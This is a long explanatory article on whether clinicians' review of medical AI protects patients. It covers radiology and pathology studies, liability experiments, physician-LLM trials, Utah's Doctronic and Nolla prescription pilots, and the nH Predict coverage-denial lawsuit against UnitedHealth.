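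The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Doctors who agreed with an alert were much more likely to refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's resuscitation instructions. Those steps could affect whether the patient dies within 30 days, and therefore how accurate the doctor's agreement appears.

Still, the contrast with Northwell makes sense, because a radiologist can search the scan for the clot, while a doctor has no comparable way to check a prediction of whether a very ill patient will die within a month.

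### Knowing how the system fails

Radiologists at Northwell had evidence they could check, and apparently the time and authority to act on it. Other clinicians may lack one or more of these. In a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement amounts to oversight only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

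Clinicians need to know about the software they use because it can fail for reasons they would not guess. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts an example from the law professor W. Nicholson Price. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to detect features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist at another hospital would see only the prediction. Price also notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5 percent of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

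Clinicians may not find out from experience either. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that they cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or detect on their own that the software has begun to perform differently on new patients. The lung-clot figures suggest how hard such a change would be to detect. A radiologist who reads 10.4 of these scans a month will see about one clot a month. If the software misses 15 percent of clots, that radiologist will see a miss about every six months. If the miss rate doubled, they would see one about every three months, which they could easily attribute to chance.

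The whole health system handled more than 1,200 such scans a month once the software was in use at its main sites. Someone comparing all the reports would see misses rise from about 18 a month to about 36. So the information a clinician needs to doubt the software on a particular day often has to come from someone who monitors it across the hospital.

Poor performance for small groups of patients is even harder to notice. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that a single reviewer will overlook harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and describes human-in-the-loop oversight as closer to symbolic reassurance than to real protection. The Northwell results are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim, but Northwell's overall figures don't show whether radiologists there caught errors equally well for every group.

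### Finding time to check

Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls the effort of confirming or rejecting software recommendations "verification work". If software labels a patient as high risk, the clinician often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition is already clear. Modi writes that hospital staff can receive dozens of alerts in a shift. At two minutes each, 36 alerts would take a doctor 72 minutes of a twelve-hour shift.

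Better software does not necessarily make alerts less of a burden. Modi cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Systems from different vendors can also produce overlapping or contradictory alerts, leaving the clinician to work out which one to believe.

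There is less direct evidence that lack of time makes clinicians accept wrong advice in practice. Radiologists might reject fewer flags at night if tiredness made them more accepting. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, they rejected 18.5 percent of flags on day shifts and 15.4 percent on night shifts, but the differences between shifts were not statistically significant. More of the night scans also came from the emergency department, so the cases were not quite the same. Shift is also a crude measure of time pressure, since a night shift can be quieter than a day shift.

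According to The Regulatory Review, Price thinks that rushed care is most common in hospitals that are short of money. These hospitals are also the least able to test software themselves, so they rely more on the clinicians who have the least time.

### Authority to depart from an alert

A clinician who is confident that an alert is wrong may lack the authority to override it, even when a colleague has that authority. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires a nurse to order a blood test and call a doctor whenever a sepsis alert sounds. The nurse can see that the patient's pulse is high because he has just walked back from the bathroom, but unless the protocol lets her cancel the alert, she has to order the test or break the rule. The doctor she calls can cancel the alert but has not seen the patient.

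*The EU AI Act*, a guide for health-care facilities, explains that European law requires a hospital to designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk AI system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. A nurse using the system at three in the morning may not have that authority. The hospital could comply by appointing a supervisor in another department, who would be of little use to her at that hour.

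Clinicians who have formal authority to override AI may use it less if managers monitor how they use it. Modi describes hospitals that track override rates and review dashboards of compliance with AI recommendations. If clinicians have to explain themselves only when they depart from the software, following it can seem safer than relying on their own judgment. Hospitals have a good reason to collect override rates, because a sudden rise may be the first sign that a system has stopped working properly. Tracking becomes a problem when managers treat a high rate as a fault in the clinician.

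### Being able to intervene

The authority to override an AI system is of little use if the clinician learns of the problem too late. With decision support, nothing happens until the clinician acts, but "agentic" systems, the subject of *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, can start actions and coordinate several steps themselves. To stop one safely, a clinician may need to know what it has already done and what it will do next. If it has ordered a drug, cancelling the recommendation on the screen may not cancel the order.

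Clinician override may also miss errors when software clears patients without a doctor's review. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a system for prostate scans that rules out some cases and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Users must also be able to send a case to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor or the output does not seem to fit the scan. But they may see no reason to intervene when the system clears, with high confidence, a good-quality image of a man who has cancer.

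Clinicians also need the skill to work without the software. In one international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients thought an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the gut with a camera, had to oversee the AI. The endoscopists worried about becoming dependent on it.

A 2025 study from Poland suggests that they may be right to worry. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four centres began using AI for some patients. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

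The study was observational, so something else may have changed. For instance, the patients whom the centres examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. But if doctors did lose skill, override is weaker, because they use the same skill to find adenomas unaided and to notice those the software has missed. A hospital could not quickly restore that skill by changing its rules.

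### Why disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Even a clinician who meets all four conditions may have reasons not to override. In the thyroid case from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, suppose the endocrinologist, who thinks the flagged lump is harmless, puts the chance of cancer at *p*. The endocrinologist's two choices then have these costs:

- Overriding the flag costs the time needed to document and explain the decision, plus *p* times the cost of being blamed if the lump turns out to be cancer.
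- Accepting the flag costs almost nothing, because the patient is the one who has the biopsy.

Accepting the software's alarm is safer for the endocrinologist at every value of *p*, even when *p* is so low that a biopsy would do the patient more harm than good. Only concern for the patient gives the endocrinologist a reason to override it. If the software had called the lump harmless and the endocrinologist had suspected cancer, ordering a biopsy would have carried little risk of blame. This difference in risk therefore discourages clinicians mainly from dismissing alarms, which leads to extra tests and worry for patients.

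Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They point out that the doctor's task varies greatly with the technology. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores themselves, without regulation. The generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no health regulator has reviewed. In all of these cases, the doctor who must approve the output is the final safeguard, even though some of the tools have been tested much less than others.

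Interviews suggest that physicians feel responsible for decisions they make with AI advice. One doctor in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said of prescribing with such advice, "it's still 100% on me." Another was unsure how a record of accepting or rejecting the advice might affect their liability. All ten physicians feared that a doctor who relied on the software without thinking could be negligent, so they saw a legal risk in accepting advice too.

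*It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports that a physician who had testified in a malpractice case compared the software to a colleague. A doctor who departs from professional guidelines on a colleague's suggestion is still answerable for doing so, and this physician expected the law to treat AI advice the same way. Other physicians wanted to know that their hospital would back them if the software's advice differed from the guidelines. On this view, doctors are safest when they follow advice that the guidelines, the hospital and the software all support, and most exposed when they override it.

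### How mock jurors judge an override

Few malpractice cases involving medical AI have reached court, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

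In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the doctor gave, and what the AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
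|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the recommendation | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the recommendation | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Both research teams emphasise how participants judged doctors for accepting or rejecting the same advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting it than for accepting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two judgements. They conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

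The effect of override is easier to isolate by comparing doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support, because a doctor who rejects standard advice is also giving unusual treatment. In the 2020 experiment, going against the AI lowered ratings of the doctor's reasonableness by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or unusual. In 2023, it lowered Americans' ratings by 0.42 points, again for both doses.

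The penalty was only about a third as large in the later experiment, perhaps because the public had become less impressed by AI or because the two samples differed in other ways. Among German physicians, the penalty was clear only for the unusual dose, and among German laypeople only for the standard one. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size evidently depends on who is judging.

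Missed diagnoses produced larger effects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

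Disagreeing with the AI hurt radiologists far more than agreeing with it helped them. Participants were more sympathetic to radiologists when told about the software's error rates. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. A hospital that measures its software's errors may therefore protect its patients and also protect its doctors in court.

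The way a radiologist works with the software also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people considered a case where the AI had flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag. Reading scans twice might well improve care, but many radiologists do not have time to do it.

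None of these participants sat through a trial, heard rival experts or deliberated with other jurors, and most real claims settle before trial. The scenarios also cover only decisions that ended in harm. This is realistic, because patients rarely sue over an override that was right, but it means doctors are punished for bad overrides and get no credit for good ones.

Making doctors more liable may not make them check AI recommendations more carefully. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which moderate liability leads physicians to use AI too little, while heavy liability can lead them to use it too much because it gives the developer a stronger incentive to make the software accurate. Nobody has tested this in a hospital.

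### Price's case against relying on the individual clinician

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that placing final responsibility on the physician poorly reflects how modern medicine works. Regulators such as the FDA can check whether a system works in general, and hospitals can check whether it works locally. The clinician in the room is supposed to know the patient and the setting well enough to make up for whatever they leave undone. Price says research shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for this. Michigan Law summarises his view as being that they are often unavailable, ineffective or both.

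In the short term, he proposes keeping the clinician but narrowing the job. A hospital would specify what the clinician has to check, train them to do it and continue to monitor the system. For the lung-clot software, it might ask radiologists to search every scan for clots regardless of the software's output, and have a central team check whether the software is getting worse. This division fits the field data well, because radiologists are good at finding a clot on a scan but none of them sees enough scans to measure an error rate.

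In the longer term, Price wants developers to test systems for use with little clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples of the results afterwards. He thinks such systems could bring care to places with few specialists. But at Northwell, the software used alone would have missed about 15 percent of the confirmed clots, nearly all of which radiologists found. A clinic with no radiologist might still prefer the software to nothing, but a hospital with radiologists would lose an effective check if it relied on the software alone.

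## When the human check lowers accuracy or is removed

Radiologists at Northwell corrected the lung-clot software far more often than they wrongly overruled it, so the check helped their patients. When a system is more accurate, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they might reject. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, the AI was right in 97.7 percent of the diagnoses and the pathologists who used it in 91.7 percent. On those figures, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis about 26 times when the AI was wrong, and a wrong one about 340 times when it was right.

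Suppose an AI system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a clinician corrects half of its 50 errors. If the clinician also replaces 25 of the 950 right answers with wrong ones, the benefit is gone, and 25 is only 2.6 percent of them. In general, the check raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f

where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the clinician spoils. When the AI is 80 percent accurate, c has to be more than 4 times f. At 95 percent it has to be more than 19 times f, and at 99 percent more than 99 times.

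### How radiologists misuse correct predictions

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied why good advice can fail to help. They recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays using the image alone or the image plus an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

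The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses got better when those predictions were highly confident and worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

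An invented example shows why double counting evidence does more damage than giving the AI too little weight. Suppose 10 percent of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31 percent. The AI's prediction also multiplies the odds by four. If it depends entirely on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 31 percent. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence arrives at 16 to 9, or 64 percent, and so is less accurate than without AI. One who also discounts the AI, and multiplies by only two, arrives at 47 percent, which is still too high. If the AI's evidence had been new, 64 percent would have been right, and the radiologist who discounted it would still have been closer than without AI.

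This is consistent with the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists, because someone who gives the AI too little weight on average will still move towards its advice when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, depending on what the AI predicts, and few should go to a radiologist with AI. This is an argument against the usual practice of having radiologists work with AI, but many patients would still have a human reader. The algorithm also dates from 2019 and lacked the clinical history that helped the radiologists.

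### Doctors working with language models

In the best-known example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 30).

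Many of the physicians may have missed the right answer because the chatbot never showed it to them, not because they read it and rejected it. The researchers wrote and refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, whereas the physicians had to write their own, and a third of them had used the chatbot at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. Physicians and GPT-4 also earned credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a program that can write long answers without tiring.

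*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) compares eight studies published between 2024 and 2026. In all eight, the AI scored higher than the physicians. Only three also tested physicians working with AI: the trial just described, a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients' treatment, and a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues on difficult published cases.

| Study | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
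|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh 2025, management (92 physicians) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025, right diagnosis among ten suggestions (20 physicians) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Physicians using AI closed about 11 percent of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone in the first study, 91 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. They never outperformed the AI alone, but they nearly matched it in the management trial. How much a doctor's involvement lowers accuracy appears to depend on the task and on how the doctor uses the software.

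All three studies used models that are now several generations old. The newer studies in the comparison mostly tested the AI by itself. In one from 2026, OpenAI's o1 scored 89 percent on management questions, compared with 34 percent for physicians. If doctors using the AI closed only half of that gap, they would fall much further short of the AI's own score than they did in 2024.

### The argument for AI deciding alone

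In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They argue as follows:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, suggesting possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
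2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. Keeping a human in the loop to correct the AI is therefore likely to make care worse.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence for it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining humans with AI improved results where the humans had been better than the AI. Where the AI had been better, the combination did worse than AI alone. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, but most may have been in other fields. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker, because the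 teams may still have matched the AI.

The essay's main explanation is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust advice from software even after hearing that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The radiologists in Agarwal's study fit this explanation because they gave the AI too little weight, but their double counting is a separate problem that more trust in the AI would not fix.

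Two of the four essayists have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. All four expect autonomous AI to be ready for some tasks, perhaps many, by 2030, but they concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

Physicians' replies varied in quality. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, and called medicine an art. His point is about what patients want and doesn't address the claim about accuracy. In a survey covered by EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99 percent of physicians wanted to keep final authority, as one would expect whether or not the essay is right.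 Vinay Prasad, also a physician, thought the essay's central claim was entirely possible.

Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and doctors have learned over decades that improving such steps does not reliably make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. But that trial tested clinicians working with AI, so Emanuel and the Khoslas could reply that the clinicians reduced the AI's benefit. Settling the question would require a trial that also included AI acting alone.

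### From written cases to patients

A written case makes the AI's task easier, because someone has already talked to and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Some of the comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one study that Medical Economics describes, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

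The 2026 study of o1 included a harder test, using the records of 76 real emergency patients. The model worked only from text and did not treat anyone. At the first assessment, it gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for physicians, a difference of nine patients. Adam Rodman, who worked on Goh's 2024 trial, told Narang (2026) that such results hold up with real clinical data but do not show that using the model would improve patients' care. He sees it more as a second set of eyes.

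Some evidence also comes from ordinary care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reviews a study of common acute complaints, including 199 cases in which the AI and the physician made different recommendations. In 111 of them, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, and the worse one came from the physician 71 times and from the AI 40 times. Always following the AI would have been better than always following the physicians, but it would still have meant following 40 poor recommendations. Not all of these disagreements are overrides, because a physician can disagree with the AI without having seen its recommendation.

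The essay by Emanuel and the Khoslas is least convincing for unusual patients. Medical Economics reports that physicians equalled or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 language models on real requests from primary-care doctors to specialists, where the models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases. The inequality above weights every mistake equally. If the AI's few errors include missed heart attacks, and the correct answers that doctors wrongly change are mostly about which test to order first, a human check that lowers average accuracy could still save lives.

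Agarwal and colleagues' calculation suggests keeping doctors for the unusual cases. A hospital could try to do this by sending cases to a doctor when the AI's confidence is low. This works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If it gave a wrong answer about a rare disease with high confidence, the hospital would not send the case to a doctor, even though the patient needed one.

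Nobody has settled who would be responsible for such an error. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI will inevitably make mistakes, as doctors do, and that liability and payment issues need to be solved before AI care can spread.

### Review after the consultation

Another option is to let the AI talk to the patient and have a physician review the case before the patient receives any advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system built on a language model.

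The system interviews the patient by text chat while a second program checks each of the system's replies and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. Later, a physician reads the note and message alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician can still override the system, but no longer needs to be present during the interview.

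In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with early-career primary-care physicians and with a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases. g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were better too. Reviewing its cases also took physicians less time than full consultations in earlier research.

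The comparison probably favors g-AMIE, because doctors do not normally interview patients by text chat while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues say their study likely underestimates clinicians' abilities. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview. The estimate of time saved comes from a comparison with separate studies.

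The reviewer also depends heavily on what the AI asked. A physician reading the transcript can see the patient's answers, but has to notice that a question about chest pain is missing, and cannot see that the patient looks grey. One note from the study left out that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. If reviewing is quicker because physicians read less carefully, the time saved does not benefit the patient.

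### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah plans to let Doctronic's AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. Their January 2026 agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

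The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals issued by AI. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, physicians check random samples. The software may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

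Accounts differ on when prior approval ends. The pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems says it covers the first 250 patients, and that decisions for the next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* says that physicians must approve the first 250 decisions for each category of drug, which would take much longer. The state also says the company must show consistent safety before moving on. Physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the pilot had produced no results for the software acting alone.

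Results from the first five months show how often the physicians agreed with it. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When it advised caution instead, physicians thought this justified 69 percent of the time and excessive 31 percent of the time. Out of 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's recommendation | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
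|---|---|---|
| Renew | About 66 | About 6 |
| Hold back | About 19 | About 9 |

Without prior approval, those six or so prescriptions would have gone out against a physician's judgment, though not necessarily with harm to the patients. About three months into the pilot, the state said in a status report, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic rated its reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, for the same reasons as in the lung-clot studies. Some of the 66 agreements could be shared mistakes, and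 the physician could have been wrong about some of the six.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it can't justify the later phases, which remove that review.

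Missing information may be a bigger problem than the absence of a physician. The software works from a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, which does not show a recent blood test, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a pregnancy. A physician who has only that record can't fill these gaps either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, the only area the pilot covers.

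The memorandum nevertheless recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment. A strict requirement could shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. Going without medication is dangerous too, and pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills from dispensing records. The memorandum does propose removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill.

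### What consent and recourse remain

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives patients more information than most hospital patients get about AI. Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must disclose the AI and tell patients how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge these disclosures. The company must report complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Patients can ask for a physician's review in every phase.

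The required disclosures do not include whether a physician will approve the prescription before it goes out. This looks like material information, because the answer changes from one phase to the next and people in the trust experiments cared so much about a clinician's involvement.

The agreement leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact, but the company's terms of service were meant to limit them. According to the memorandum, the terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor-patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient could therefore have agreed to the AI and, on the same website, to terms meant to prevent a claim over its mistakes. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.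 However, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether such a company is responsible in the same way as a prescribing doctor.

A second Utah pilot, by Nolla Health, began in October 2026 and lets software write initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10 percent monthly. Each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so a patient could reasonably believe that a person made the decision.

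Monthly samples can reveal that a system is getting worse, but they do little to protect individual patients. If the software made 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were dangerous, a 10 percent sample would have about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them, perhaps weeks after the patient started the drug. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

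After that, the patient has to notice the mistake. Patients know at once when the software holds back a renewal, and they can ask for a physician. But if it approves a renewal it should have held back, they receive their usual pills and have no reason to complain until they feel ill.

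## How insurers' algorithms and reviewing doctors decide on coverage

A patient can ask for a physician when Doctronic's software holds back a renewal. If an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or other clinician has usually already approved the refusal, because federal and state rules require it. But that reviewer works for the insurer or a company it hired, and has usually never met the patient. The insurer's software often determines which requests the reviewer sees.

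### From request to denial letter

In the hip-fracture example, the doctor wants three weeks in a rehabilitation centre and the insurer's software predicts two. Insurers differ in the details, but the request typically goes through four steps:

1. The rehabilitation centre sends the insurer the patient's diagnosis, her clinical notes and the number of days it wants covered.
2. Software compares the request with the insurer's coverage criteria, or the patient with similar past patients. It approves a request that clearly qualifies and sends a doubtful one to a person. Here it might approve two weeks and mark the third for review.
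3. A nurse or coordinator reads the file and may ask for missing documents. If the request still seems to fall short, one of the insurer's doctors decides. The patient's own doctor may be able to argue the case by phone, which insurers call a peer-to-peer review.
4. The insurer sends a letter with its decision, the reason for it and instructions for appealing.

In a 2025 survey, 84 percent of commercial insurers already used AI tools, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Insurers have consistently said they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests.

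Nobody asks the patient to consent to any of this. She accepted the plan's terms when she enrolled, perhaps years before she broke her hip, and those terms may not mention the software.

Even if a person makes every denial, as insurers say, the software can still have a large effect on who gets coverage. Suppose 1,000 patients request a treatment they all qualify for, and reviewers mistakenly deny 10 percent of the requests they see, perhaps because a document is missing. If the software approves 900 requests and sends the other 100 to the reviewers, 10 patients are wrongly denied coverage. If the insurer adjusts the software to approve only 600, the reviewers see 400 requests and wrongly deny 40, even though they work just as carefully as before and still make every denial themselves.

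The example assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate however many requests they see. With four times as many requests, they would probably have less time for each. Automation bias could also make them more likely to deny a request because the software marked it as doubtful. But reviewers who notice that most marked requests qualify might approve them more readily.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

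The best-known lawsuit over such software is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. The families of two deceased patients filed it in 2023, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, under which older and disabled Americans get their Medicare benefits from a private insurer instead of directly from the government.

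UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Plaintiffs suing the insurer allege that it used these predictions to stop paying for nursing-home care that patients' own doctors thought was still needed. They also allege that the company set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) quotes their claim that the software "has a 90% error rate", but that figure covers only denials that patients appealed.

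If the software predicts a stay of 20 days, a 1 percent margin is less than five hours. A target that applied to each patient would leave a reviewing doctor almost no room to disagree with the prediction. If the target applied to the average stay, the doctor could give one patient an extra week, but other patients would have to leave earlier than predicted to offset it. A doctor could still have signed every denial under either kind of target.

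UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions and calls the idea a "faulty premise". In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that dispute for later in the case.

Judge John Tunheim had already dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both depend on the plan documents, in which UnitedHealth stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If doctors signed the denials but almost always followed the software, the court may have to decide whether those doctors made the decisions.

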